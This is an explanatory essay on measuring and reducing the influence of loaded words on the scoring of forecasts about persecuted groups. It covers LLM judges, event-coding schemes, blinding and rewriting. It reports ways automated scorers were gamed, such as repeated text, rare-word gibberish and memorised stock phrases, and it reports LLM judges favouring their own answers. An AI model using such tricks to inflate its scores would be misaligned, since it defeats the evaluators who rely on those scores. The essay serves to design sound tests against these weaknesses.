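A single set of answers isn't enough to tell a general bias from a judge's reaction to one phrase. *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), a patent from Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE admissions test, describes a way to do this at scale. The procedure is to score many responses, make the same kind of change to each, score them again and average the difference, called the score lift. Changes are also combined, for instance by repeating a text and adding words from the question, to see whether two tricks raise scores more together than separately.

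For social forecasts, the author should list the events in each set before writing the plain and loaded versions. The scenarios should have different outcomes, and the reference outcome in some should be a massacre. Otherwise a judge that marked down every answer containing "genocide" would look accurate.

Judges also score the same text differently from one run to the next. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as reviewers of machine-learning papers and measured how much a model's scores varied when it reviewed the same paper ten times. On a 10-point scale, the standard deviation was about 0.5 for four of the models and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If a judge varies as much as Gemini did, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 1.75, so the 2-point gap between B and C could easily be chance. Averaging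 over 100 pairs reduces the standard deviation from this source of error to about 0.18.

A neutral paraphrase helps show how much of a change in score comes from loaded words. *Framing Matters* (2026) uses one to measure how often a model changes its decision when the wording changes but the framing does not. A paraphrase of B might be: "To travel between towns, the traders will need to carry a pass, which officials will enforce. They will lose their licences by order of the market authority." If the judge's scores move as much between two plain versions as between plain and loaded ones, the judge is sensitive to rewording in general.

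A test that finds no effect also needs checking, because it may be too weak to detect one. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found little preference for papers in the style of native English speakers, so they told three of the judges to put substantial weight on linguistic style. Those judges then scored the native-style version higher 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as the other version, which showed that the test could detect a bias. Someone testing forecast scoring could tell a judge to reward moral seriousness and check that the measured vocabulary effect rises.

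All of this depends on the plain and loaded versions predicting the same events. The most direct check is to show each version separately to people who don't know the study's purpose and ask them to list every actor, action, target and time. If the lists for a pair differ, the author rewrites or drops it. The two versions must also match in their use of "may" and "will", because a hedge changes what a forecast predicts.

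Software can do some of the checking that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared the embeddings of original and rewritten passages and found a similarity of at least 0.997 out of 1 for every style. A separate measure of factual consistency varied more, from 0.895 to 0.982. High similarity is weak evidence that a two-sentence forecast has kept its meaning, because adding "not" can reverse the prediction. Counting negative words is no better. Mendelsohn and colleagues give the example "A violently attacked B", which is strongly negative although the writer may have nothing against B. If a paraphrase swapped A and B, the count would stay the same even though the attacker and victim had changed places.

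### What essay-scoring machines rewarded

Testing companies faced this problem decades before LLM judges existed. In 1966 Ellis Page, who pioneered automatic essay scoring, reasoned that a computer could not determine whether a student's words were apt, but could count those that were not on a list of common words. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, argues that the field never really moved beyond this approach. A later ETS program, e-rater, scored vocabulary partly by the rarity and length of the words.

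Some early attempts to fool essay-scoring programs succeeded. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) found that repeating paragraphs could inflate a score, and that stock phrases such as "on the other hand" could have an outsized effect. Perelman and three students wrote a program that produced gibberish full of rare words. He submitted 38 of its essays to an e-rater practice site. All scored at least 4 out of 6, and sixteen scored 6. However, fourteen of those sixteen were also long, at 950 to 999 words, so vocabulary alone can't explain the scores. In 2014, ETS researchers had found only a modest gain when they replaced 5 per cent of an essay's words with longer, rarer ones.

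Results for later systems are mixed. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) reports that neural essay scorers marked down rare words such as "legerdemain". *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) reports that adding three carefully chosen words to a 350-word essay could change the predicted score by 50 per cent. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) tested a scorer they had built on the language model DeBERTa. Adding ten words typical of high-scoring essays lowered the score by an average of 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Pasting in the whole essay a second time raised it by 0.93, which made length a much more reliable way to raise the score than vocabulary.

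The best evidence that a modern system can ignore vocabulary comes from Walsh and Ivan's *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (March 2026). The paper studied a test in which students write how they would handle a situation, such as two friends clashing over a group project. Language models pick out features of each answer, such as evidence of collaboration, and a regression turns those features into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan had GPT-5 mini rewrite each of 545 answers by 318 students at six reading levels without changing its meaning, then scored them all again.

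The original answers had an average reading level of grade 10.5 and an average score of 3.11. When rewritten at grade 3.2, they averaged 2.89 (a change of −0.19 standard deviations), and at grade 13.2 they averaged 3.22 (+0.10). One answer kept its score of 4.6 after the rewrite replaced words like "acknowledging" and "efficiency" and lowered it from grade 11.7 to grade 2.5. The simplest versions were also shorter, averaging 42 words against 54, so length or missing detail may explain some of their small drop in score.

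This is good evidence about one system. Walsh and Ivan both work for the company that runs the test, and they changed vocabulary and sentence structure together, so two opposite effects could in principle have cancelled out. The system's design probably also limited the effect of wording, since a regression that counts signs of collaboration leaves less room for it than a judge model that reads a paragraph and picks a number.

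### From long words to moral ones

A scoring system can ignore "utilise" and still react to "genocide". Replacing "use" with "utilise" adds no information about the river traders, so a judge that scores content will ignore the change. "Genocide" is about the traders' fate, so the same judge can be expected to respond to it. Ravindran and Choi suggest that their scorer resisted the added words because they did not fit the essay's topic. That protection would not help here, because atrocity vocabulary fits the topic of persecution.

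One of Walsh and Ivan's results supports the same conclusion. They added a stock sentence in which the student promises to be "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental". This raised the average score from 3.11 to 3.28, a small gain but larger than the most sophisticated rewrite achieved. The sentence has some relevance in a test of personal skills, but a student can memorise it and attach it to any answer, much as a forecaster can attach "dehumanisation" to any account of a minority.

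Macharla Vasu and colleagues showed that the same judges' scores can depend on one kind of wording but hardly on another. They rewrote 504 papers in native and non-native styles, and in confident and cautious ones. The native style, with its more varied and advanced vocabulary, scored higher 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as the non-native style. The confident version scored higher 1.3 to 7 times as often as the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21 per cent of the papers only in their confident version, and 2.8 per cent only in their cautious version. Answer A is worded very confidently, so a judge may reward its certainty as well as its vocabulary.

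Emotional words can also sway models. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) had seven models rate how acceptable the same actions were with and without an added emotion, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". In the most sensitive model, positive emotions raised ratings by an average of 1.21 points on a 7-point scale and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. Human raters showed no such systematic shift. The effect on forecast scores might be smaller, because an emotion can be relevant to a moral rating, while "sickening" is not relevant to whether officials will issue passes.

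*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) provides the closest evidence on atrocity vocabulary. It tested how models label reports of violence in West Africa. In one test, single words and phrases were inserted into reports of events in Cameroon to see how often the label changed. Labels changed most often when the added words explicitly condemned an actor's conduct, and the study concludes that moral and legal judgements could override the facts of the event. "Brutally" and "executed" also affected the labels. Some of those changes may have been correct, because "executed" can describe a different act from "killed", but "brutally" does not change the actor, action or target.

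None of these models had a reference outcome to compare the text with. A judge that has one should be harder to sway, if what Chandak and colleagues found for short answers also holds for paragraphs. A more capable judge may also help, since GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were among the models least affected by emotion words. But a judge that is capable and agrees well with people can still be swayed by wording. In the peer-review study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched human reviewers' scores better than any other model did, and better than the humans matched each other, but it also had the strongest preference for confident prose.

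## Coding predicted events into neutral behavioural categories

In event coding, coders reduce each forecast to the events it predicts before anyone scores it. They don't judge the answer's quality, so loaded words can affect the score only if a coder mistakes one for a prediction.

Political scientists have long used the method to turn news reports into data. Hu, Skorupa Parolin and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Codebook Knowledge with NLI and ChatGPT for Zero-Shot Political Relation Classification*, describe the result as triplets of source, action and target. With some changes, the method also works on forecasts.

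### From a paragraph to a list of records

Answer C reads, "In a sickening act of dehumanisation, officials will make the traders carry a pass to travel between towns. With the cruelty of a pogrom, the market authority will cancel their licences."

The coder first splits the text into claims. C contains two claims about what will happen, and its opening phrases only comment on them. Several claims about one event count once. For example, predictions that officials will issue passes, police will check them and guards will turn back anyone without one all describe a single pass system. ACLED, a project that records political violence and protest around the world, has a similar rule. When the same actors interact in two ways in the same place on the same day, its researchers usually record one event to avoid double-counting.

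For each claim, the coder then writes down the actor, action, target and time. C's first claim becomes "officials; require a pass for travel; river traders; within six months". The answer gives no date, so the coder uses the period in the question.

The coder next records the mode, which is the status the answer gives to the event. An event can be predicted ("officials will"), possible ("officials may"), negated ("officials will not") or past ("officials have already"). A forecast of travel passes but "no genocide" is coded as a predicted travel restriction and a negated killing. Only predicted events should count towards the score. If possible events counted in full, a forecaster could put "may" in front of every known form of persecution at little risk. Statements about past events, such as answer A's claim that the traders' dehumanisation "is complete", only repeat the account.

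In the schemes political scientists use, the mode can change the category. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Algerian activist's hunger strike against the security forces. Announcing the strike is coded as THREATEN, carrying it out as PROTEST, and ending it after negotiations as YIELD.

Such rules cause trouble with forecasts, where nearly every claim is about the future. A model that applied them literally to answer B might code the pass system as a threat to restrict travel. One way to avoid this is to rewrite each predicted claim as if the six months were over, for example "Officials made the traders carry a pass." The coder can then reserve the threat category for predictions that someone will make a threat, such as "A minister will threaten to expel the traders," which does not predict an expulsion.

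The coder then assigns each record to a behavioural category and compares the list with the reference outcome, which must have been coded by the same rules. The categories need the most thought, because the obvious source is an existing scheme.

### Loaded labels in standard schemes

The best-known scheme is CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), which has more than 200 detailed codes under 20 root categories. Most of the codes name plain actions. *CAMEO Conflict and Mediation Event Observations Codebook* (Schrodt and Yilmaz, 2007) lists "Confiscate property", "Impose curfew" and "Expel or deport individuals". The root category "Yield" covers easing measures such as lifting a curfew or returning property.

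The category for mass violence is less neutral. Code 201 is mass expulsion, 202 is mass killings and 203 is "Engage in ethnic cleansing". Code 203 covers the same acts as the other two when they target an ethnic group. Schrodt and Yilmaz explain that coders can use it "only if reporters use that particular terminology". Coders also rely mainly on the reporter's wording to decide whether killings count as "mass" killings under code 202, and whether to code an act as torture or ordinary physical assault.

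Suppose the river traders are an ethnic group. "The army will ethnically cleanse the river towns" would get code 203, and "The army will force all the traders out of the river towns" would get 201. The loaded forecast scores nothing if the reference outcome is 201, and the plain forecast scores nothing if the test's author wrote "ethnic cleansing" in the reference. Even a perfect coder would reproduce this vocabulary effect, because it is part of the codebook.

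The rule makes sense for news because a coder who sees only the opening of a report usually can't establish why soldiers emptied a village. Schrodt and Yilmaz advise anyone who wants to measure ethnic cleansing to study events between particular pairs of actors. Elsewhere they tell coders to disregard the reporter's choice of words. When a report says that attackers "murdered" a policeman during an attack on a patrol, the coder files it under the general code for military force. Coders should always treat the wording of forecasts the same way.

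GDELT Cloud, an event-data service, still uses CAMEO's code numbers and labels, with newly written definitions. A researcher who pasted the full list of labels into a prompt would give the coder the term "ethnic cleansing".

PLOVER (Political Language Ontology for Verifiable Event Records) is a simpler successor to CAMEO that drops the detailed codes. In Hu and colleagues' conversion table, CAMEO's mass-violence category joins other physical attacks under ASSAULT. This removes the loaded label, but it puts a beating and a massacre in the same category. PLOVER is also too coarse for the river traders, because CAMEO's "Coerce" category, which becomes COERCE in PLOVER, includes administrative restrictions, confiscations, arrests and deportations. Both of B's predictions would presumably go there, as would a wrong forecast of mass arrests and seized homes, which would then be scored as perfect.

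ACLED comes closer to purely behavioural names. Its 25 sub-event types include "Attack", "Abduction/forced disappearance" and "Looting/property destruction", and none is called genocide or ethnic cleansing. Its codebook leaves larger groupings such as wars and campaigns to the user, and it does not allow "terrorists" or "insurgents" as types of actor. Some categories still involve judgement. "Excessive force against protesters" has an evaluative name, although it is defined concretely as lethal violence, or violence causing serious injury, against peaceful protesters. Coders also have to make a legal distinction when state forces detain someone, which counts as an "arrest" within the standard judicial process and an "abduction" outside it.

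ACLED would also miss most of what happens to the traders. It tracks violence, demonstrations and a limited selection of other important developments, and a cancelled market licence is unlikely to qualify.

A dataset can also combine a loaded title with a behavioural definition. The PITF atrocities codebook defines atrocities as the deliberate use of lethal violence against non-combatant civilians by actors in a wider political or military conflict. *The Ethnic One-Sided Violence Dataset Codebook* (Schubiger and Fjelde, 2019) covers a related subject under a less emotive title. A trained human coder can probably apply the PITF definition without being influenced by the word "atrocities", but a language model may not.

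### A scheme for the treatment of a group

None of these schemes suits social forecasts about a minority, so a test author will probably have to write a new one. The proposal below is untested.

| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| Registration | An authority counts, lists or marks members of the group |
| Legal status | An authority changes their citizenship, voting rights or standing in court |
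| Livelihood | An authority or employer stops or limits their work or trade |
| Movement | An authority limits where they may travel or live |
| Property | Somebody takes, destroys or bars them from owning property |
| Detention | Somebody confines them |
| Expulsion | Somebody forces them out of a town, region or country |
| Injury | Somebody physically harms them without killing them |
| Killing | Somebody kills them |
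| Easing | An authority relaxes or removes one of the measures above |
| Protection | Somebody prevents or punishes harm to them |

The codebook also needs rules for borderline cases. An identity card belongs under registration if it only identifies the holder, and under movement if people can't travel without it. For example, a card belongs under movement if police check for it at every bridge and turn back traders who don't have one. A cancelled market licence belongs under livelihood even though a licence is a document.

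The category "killing" covers both one death and a thousand, so the coder should also record the scale in bands fixed in advance, such as 1–9, 10–99, 100–999 and 1,000 or more. Otherwise the forecast "a trader will die in custody" would match a massacre. The scheme has no category for speech, so a test whose reference outcome includes hostile speeches or newspaper campaigns would need one.

An answer that predicts no change produces an empty list. If the reference list is also empty, the answer should get full marks. If the reference list contains an event, the answer should get none. Without this rule, the calculation would divide zero by zero.

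### Scoring the four answers

The reference outcome for the river traders contains one movement restriction, the passes, and one livelihood restriction, the lost licences. Forecasts B and C each yield the same two records. Forecast A yields one record of killing. Forecast D yields one record of easing, because it predicts that the government will let the traders own boats again. The scheme does not code D's good harvest, which is not an action towards the traders, or its prediction about the newspapers.

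Precision is the share of an answer's predicted events that appear in the reference. Recall is the share of reference events that the answer predicted. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If nothing matches, F1 is 0. The table includes two further answers that a yes-or-no matcher could not grade properly.

| Answer | Events predicted | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
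|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, loaded and wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, plain and right | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C, loaded and right | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D, plain and wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Passes, licences and expulsion from the capital | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |

The vocabulary effect between B and C is zero if the coder lists the same events for both. But a careless coder might read "the cruelty of a pogrom" as a prediction that a mob will injure traders. C would then have three records and an F1 of 0.80, making the vocabulary effect −0.20. Under event coding, loaded words can therefore lower a forecast's score as well as raise it.

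F1 also scores the answer that wrongly predicts an expulsion higher than the one that omits the licences. A relief agency might prefer the reverse, since a false prediction of expulsion could send its lorries to the wrong place. Publishing precision and recall alongside F1 shows readers which kind of error a model makes.

A vague prediction such as "officials will restrict the traders' movements" is harder to place because it has the right category but names no measure. The scorer could give half credit for matching only the category and full credit for also matching the measure. "Officials will restrict the traders' movements and make it harder for them to earn a living" would then get an F1 of 0.50.

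### Partial credit and severity

Some graders will feel that A deserves some credit for predicting that the traders' position would get worse. One way to give it is to put the categories on a scale and score answers by how close they come. Suppose easing is step 0, no change is 1, registration is 2, the restrictions on legal status, livelihood, movement and property are 3, detention and expulsion are 4, injury is 5 and killing is 6. An answer loses a sixth of a point for each step between its prediction and the reference.

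The reference is at step 3, so A, at step 6, and D, at step 0, both get 0.50, although A predicted nothing that happened. If the author merges injury with detention and expulsion, the ladder has one step fewer, and A gets 0.60 to D's 0.40. This ranks A above D even though neither forecast has changed. Reporting direction separately (worse, unchanged or better) is safer, and on that measure A is right and D is wrong.

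Severity weights, which make grave events worth more points, are riskier. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) used them to score language models' decisions in a wargame. Eight simulated nations, all run by the same model, chose from 27 actions on each of 14 days. De-escalation was worth −2 points, maintaining the status quo 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. A nation's escalation score was the weighted count of its actions, and the models never saw the weights.

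Those weights suited the question of how dangerously the models would behave, but they would be perverse for scoring forecasts. If passes and lost licences count as non-violent escalation and extermination counts as violent escalation, B gets 24 points and A gets 28.

Checking predictions against the reference removes the most obvious problem, since the extermination A predicted does not happen and earns nothing. But severity weights can bring the incentive back. If a correct prediction of killing earns 28 points and a wrong one loses one point, adding "and there will be killings" raises a forecaster's expected score whenever the chance of killings is above 1 in 29, or about 3.4 per cent. If a wrong prediction loses 28 points instead, adding it raises the expected score only when the chance is above 50 per cent. Severity weights should therefore apply equally to hits and false alarms.

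The weights are open to dispute. In its list of weights for CAMEO codes, Parus Analytics gives −6.5 to a demonstration or rally and −5.8 to a threat to impose a curfew, so it rates the rally as more hostile. Rivera and colleagues also calculated their results with two alternative scales, and a test author who uses weights should do the same.

### Whether language models follow a codebook

A forecasting test may produce thousands of answers, too many for people to code by hand, so a language model will often do the coding. Halterman and Keith doubt that such models apply the definitions they receive. In *Codebook LLMs* (2024), they criticise the "universal label assumption", the idea that a label such as "protest" has one meaning that the model already knows. They argue that a label should have the meaning given in the codebook.

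The published version of Halterman and Keith sets out seven tests of whether a model follows a codebook's definitions. Three are especially useful for atrocity vocabulary. The first adds an arbitrary exclusion to the codebook, such as a rule that a category does not apply if the document mentions an elephant, and then adds a mention of an elephant to the document. A model passes only if it applies the rule when the codebook contains it and ignores the elephant otherwise. The second test replaces the labels with uninformative ones such as LABEL_1, and the third swaps the real labels between definitions. A coder who follows the definitions should still code correctly after either change.

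Halterman and Keith ran these three tests on two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, using a codebook on political violence in Pakistan. Both models did poorly on the exclusion test, and their scores fell when the labels were generic or swapped. When the codebook had already been cut down to label names and definitions, removing the definitions as well raised Mistral's F1 from 0.20 to 0.29. In a separate set of American protest reports, the model labelled one event a "rally" because the word appeared in the first sentence, although the event fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration. A coder that matches words to labels in this way could easily put answer C in whichever category sounds most like "pogrom".

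He and colleagues ran similar tests on a task closer to social forecasts. Their main test set has 1,033 news examples, each with a marked source and target, and the model has to choose one of 15 PLOVER categories for each example. They tested Gemma2, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1, all open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They scored the models by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each category, so rare and common categories count equally.

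With only the label names, the models averaged 0.457. Short definitions raised this to 0.574, and an enriched codebook with worked examples, rules about mode and notes on confusing pairs raised it to 0.633. When He and colleagues counted only whether the models had distinguished conflict from cooperation, the gain was much smaller, from 0.893 to 0.914. So the models could already make that distinction from the names alone, and the codebook mainly helped them identify the type of event. A forecasting test depends on identifying the type of event, since both A and B are bad news for the traders.

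Hu and colleagues' system, which takes an older approach, scored higher still, at 0.824 on the same examples. It tests a text against handwritten statements such as "the source threatened to protest against the target" and then applies rules about mode and overlapping categories. Someone coding forecasts could similarly ask a model a series of narrow questions, such as whether the answer predicts that an authority will limit the traders' travel.

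He and colleagues then changed the enriched codebook without changing its meaning. On a subset of 312 examples, reversing the order of the entries changed 21.2 per cent of the models' predictions, but overall accuracy only went from 0.619 to 0.625. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would miss the problem. If each of B's two records had an independent 21.2 per cent chance of changing category, the chance that at least one would change is about 38 per cent. The rate for forecasts may be different, but two identical lists of events could get different scores just because the codebook entries were in a different order.

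Swapping the label names had a much larger effect. Across five ways of prompting the models, F1 against the swapped labels was between 0.064 and 0.191. In one example, the codebook used the label AID for the definition of a threat. The text reported that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree, and the model still answered THREATEN instead of AID.

He and colleagues caution against concluding that the models relied on the names and ignored the definitions, because the original names remained in the instructions, in some of the definitions and in the examples of how to format an answer. A model that wrote THREATEN may have been following those parts of the prompt. The enriched codebook still scored 0.519 with generic labels, which left fewer conflicting cues. This is fairly good evidence that the models made some use of the definitions.

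The two studies support giving each category a name that matches its definition. If a codebook defines "persecution" as the loss of a trading licence, the coder has to choose between the name and the definition. Naming the category "livelihood" avoids that conflict. Similar problems can arise when a model chooses between named options instead of coding text.

Larger models may be much less sensitive to changes in the prompt. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) used codebooks written for human coders as prompts for four models, including GPT 5.4 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. The tasks came from experimental economics, such as deciding whether a chat message contains a promise. Agreement with human coders was 82 to 88 per cent. Changes to the prompt's formatting, framing and wording had no significant effect on GPT 5.4, but the Qwen models were somewhat sensitive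 to them.

This is encouraging, but the tasks were easier in some respects. Çelebi and Penczynski scored the models only on messages where two human coders had agreed, which removed many hard cases. They did not swap labels, and messages from an economics experiment contain little atrocity vocabulary. So it is still unclear whether a current model would ignore "pogrom" in answer C.

A test author can easily find out by having the model code many pairs like B and C and counting how often the two lists differ. The coder should code each answer several times with the categories in different orders, and a person should check the cases where the results disagree. The coder should also not see the reference outcome, which is one of several kinds of blinding that apply to LLM judges too.

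Further training is another option. Halterman and Keith raised Mistral's F1 on the Pakistan codebook from 0.53 to 0.82 by training the model on about 21,000 hand-coded examples. Anyone building a forecasting test would probably have to pay for a comparable set of coded forecasts.

### Objections to coding

Coding does not record a forecaster's reasoning. One forecaster may predict passes because the household count gives officials the lists they need to issue them, while another predicts passes by guessing, and both receive the same score. This is acceptable for measuring accuracy, because a guesser is unlikely to be right across fifty scenarios. But a relief agency may want to know why a forecaster expects passes, since the explanation might show what would prevent them. Somebody has to grade the reasoning separately, and loaded words could influence that grade.

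Coding can also lose conditional forecasts. "If the harvest fails, the army will expel the traders" does not definitely predict an expulsion, so a simple coder would drop it. A more careful coder could record the condition and score the claim only if the harvest fails in the reference outcome. This only works if the author has decided what happens to the harvest.

Another complaint is that event coding rewards long lists. For the river traders, an answer that named all eleven categories, including contradictory ones, would have perfect recall and an F1 of 0.31. Answers A and D each made one definite prediction and scored 0. An answer that listed registration, legal status, livelihood, movement and property would score 0.57 by predicting that everything short of violence and confinement will get worse.

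Limiting the number of predictions is only a partial defence against stock answers. With a limit of three, a forecaster could answer "movement, livelihood and property" every time and score 0.80 on the river traders. The better defence is to include scenarios in which the government eases restrictions or does nothing, where this stock answer scores 0. The author should also publish the stock answer's average score, so that readers can see how much a model gains by reading the account.

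The hardest objection is that a score depends on who drew the categories. Suppose an answer predicts a curfew for the traders and a new tax that ruins their business. Under the eleven categories, the curfew counts as a movement restriction and the tax as an effect on livelihood, so the answer gets an F1 of 1. Under a finer scheme that separates curfews from passes and taxes from licences, it gets 0. The half-credit rule would give it 0.50, a compromise that does not show which scheme is right.

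Established schemes also disagree about what counts as a protest. Halterman and Keith note that CAMEO includes labour strikes and that the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records American protests, does not. A scheme's purpose also affects where it draws fine distinctions. Parus Analytics' *CAMEO Event Data Codebook* describes CAMEO as optimised for the study of mediation, so CAMEO has detailed codes for negotiators but few for bureaucratic discrimination.

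A scheme with plain names can still be incomplete. The eleven categories have no obvious place for a ban on the traders' language or the removal of their children to state schools, so a forecaster who correctly predicted either would get no credit. People from groups that have lived under such measures may notice these gaps sooner than a test author would, and they should see the scheme before it is final. An "other" category would at least show how often predictions fit none of the eleven.

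A language model may not reveal gaps in the category definitions, because it can accept an unclear category without comment where a human coder would ask about it. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, argue that researchers who use these models are tempted to skip defining their categories, and that the resulting errors bias later estimates. It is therefore worth having a few people code the first hundred answers by hand, even if a model will code the rest, because one of them will probably ask about gaps such as which category covers events involving children.

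## Blinding an LLM judge

An LLM judge can grade things that a codebook handles badly, such as whether a curfew is close enough to a pass system to earn partial credit. But the judge has to read the forecast, and words like "sickening" and "pogrom" may affect its grade along with the predictions. Blinding can hide some of these influences from the judge. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, compare blinding a judge to clinical trials, where the clinicians who assess patients often do not know which treatment each patient received.

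### What to withhold

| Withheld from the judge | Bias this reduces | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the answer | Favouring a particular model | The tester has to keep a separate key |
| The experimental condition (plain or loaded) | Marking to fit the label | The judge cannot compare the two versions side by side |
| The hypothesis | Overcorrecting for the bias under study | The prompt cannot warn the judge about loaded words |
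| The historical case behind the scenario | Crediting events that came after the forecast period | The judge cannot spot mistakes in the disguised account |
| Other judges' scores | Copying an earlier grade or reacting against it | Judges cannot correct each other's oversights |
| The answer's own loaded words | The vocabulary effect | Rewriting the answer may change its meaning |

Hiding the model's name is the easiest kind of blinding and probably the weakest. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions and then rank all eight unlabelled answers to each one. All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. When the researchers revealed which model had written each answer, the bias fell by 0.09 places. A judge can apparently favour its own answers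 without labels, so it is safer to choose a judge and a forecaster from different developers.

A judge that reads answers B and C together can detect that they differ only in tone, so the tester should submit them in separate sessions, in random order, under file names that don't reveal the condition. Separate scoring makes the comparison noisier, so it takes more pairs to measure the effect.

If the tester tells the judge in the prompt that the study is about unearned credit for atrocity vocabulary, the judge might mark C below B, and the tester would be measuring the effect of that explanation. A judge that recognises the case as Rwanda in 1962 may also credit "extermination" because of what happened in 1994, even if the forecast period was two years. The tester should therefore ask both the judge and the forecaster which country the account resembles.

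Guerra and colleagues studied something close to the effect of seeing other judges' scores. Models wrote short answers to factual questions, and six LLM judges rated each answer twice, once without other opinions and once with the opinions of six named people. The opinions changed the ratings, but in different directions for different judges. On one set of questions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when all six people were right and lower ones when all six were wrong, while four other judges did the reverse. Averaging over the panel could have hidden this difference. They suggest that a judge could rate each answer blind first, and that testers could then report whether the extra information changes the rating.

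A blinded judge still needs to read the account to tell which predictions are relevant. For example, "The port authority will forbid citizens to hire out their boats" doesn't mention the river traders, but the ban would ruin most of them because they work from hired boats.

The judge also needs the reference outcome. Guerra and colleagues had four LLM judges rate answers already known to be right or wrong. Without the correct answer, the judges gave right answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and wrong ones 2.32. With it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, widening the gap from 1.59 points to 3.30. These judges were small models, and larger ones might do better without the answer, but a judge that has to work out what will happen to the traders is making its own forecast.

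### Rewriting the answer before judging it

The answer's wording is the hardest thing to withhold from the judge, because the judge has to read some version of the answer. One possible solution is to have one model, the rewriter, turn the answer into plain statements of events, and a second model, the judge, score only those statements. Nobody appears to have tested the proposed design below on forecasts about persecuted groups.

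1. The rewriter receives the answer, the name of the group and the forecast period. It does not receive the reference outcome, which might lead it to bend a vague prediction towards the right answer.
2. It writes one sentence for each predicted event, giving the actor, action, target and time. It keeps every "may", "not" and "if", and writes "unspecified" where the answer leaves something out. It omits comments on the past and present.
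3. The judge receives these sentences, the account, the question and the reference outcome, but never the original answer.

After rewriting, answer A reads:

> Within six months, the government will start killing the river traders, with the aim of killing them all.

Answer C, with its "sickening act of dehumanisation" and "cruelty of a pogrom", becomes:

> Within six months, officials will make the river traders carry a pass to travel between towns.
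> Within six months, the market authority will cancel the river traders' licences.

At five points per reference event, C should get 10 and A should get 0. B produces the same two sentences as C, so any remaining difference between their scores is random.

Rewriting also removes formatting, which influences some judges more than it should. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five LLM judges chose text with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content in 73 to 97 per cent of pairs. Two human annotators chose the formatted text 57 per cent of the time on average.

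Rewriting does not remove the severity effect, because A's plain sentence still predicts mass killing. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found a similar limit when they tried to stop judges from favouring their own wrong answers. Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms reduced the bias, but when the judge also paraphrased the competing answer, so that both were in its own style, the bias came back. They attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with once style no longer separated the two. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) likewise reports that rewriting answers in another style reduced self-preference without removing it. In one model, the measured bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 per cent.

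A judge that would itself predict genocide whenever a government counts a minority's households may therefore favour answer A however it is worded. The reference outcome is the main protection against this. Using a rewriter from a different developer than the judge also helps, because the answers then aren't all written in the judge's own style.

There is some evidence against adding stages. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of using language models to grade open-ended work that experts had already graded. Putting one rubric in one prompt reduced errors most, and breaking the rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse. They were not trying to remove loaded wording, which is the rewriter's purpose, but each extra stage can introduce its own errors. A tester should use two stages only if two stages do better than a single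 judge on pairs like B and C.

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) describes a method that leaves the forecast's text unchanged, so no content is lost. A separate model looks for stylistic features that might sway the judge and adds a note telling the judge not to reward them. But for answer C, the note would have to mention the atrocity vocabulary. This would reveal the hypothesis to the judge, which might then score C too low.

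### How rewriting goes wrong

A rewriter can mistake a predicted event for rhetoric. In answer C, "the cruelty of a pogrom" only describes how the licences are cancelled. In "Police will stand by while a pogrom drives the traders from the market", the pogrom is the main prediction. A rewriter that deletes every loaded word might turn that sentence into "Police will stand by while the traders leave the market", which no longer predicts an attack by a mob.

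The opposite error is to add events that the forecaster never predicted. If the whole answer is "Genocide", a rewriter might write that soldiers will kill the traders, expel the survivors and take away their children. If the reference outcome includes an expulsion, the forecaster would then get credit for the rewriter's guess. A faithful version would be "Within six months, an unspecified actor will commit unspecified acts intended to destroy the river traders as a group."

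Softening is probably the most damaging error, because it can turn a specific wrong prediction into a vague one that is partly right. If the rewriter changes "exterminate" to "harm", answer A becomes "The government will harm the river traders." Cancelling licences harms them, so the judge could reasonably give A some credit.

The rewriter can also drop hedges, and a language model checking its work may not notice. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, made small edits to scientific claims and asked seven LLM judges whether each claim went beyond its evidence. The judges kept their verdict 94.5 per cent of the time when an edit left the meaning unchanged, but changed it only 31.9 per cent of the time when an edit changed the correct verdict. They were worse at noticing increases in certainty than increases in scope. If these results carry over to forecasts,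 the checker could easily miss a "may" that has become "will".

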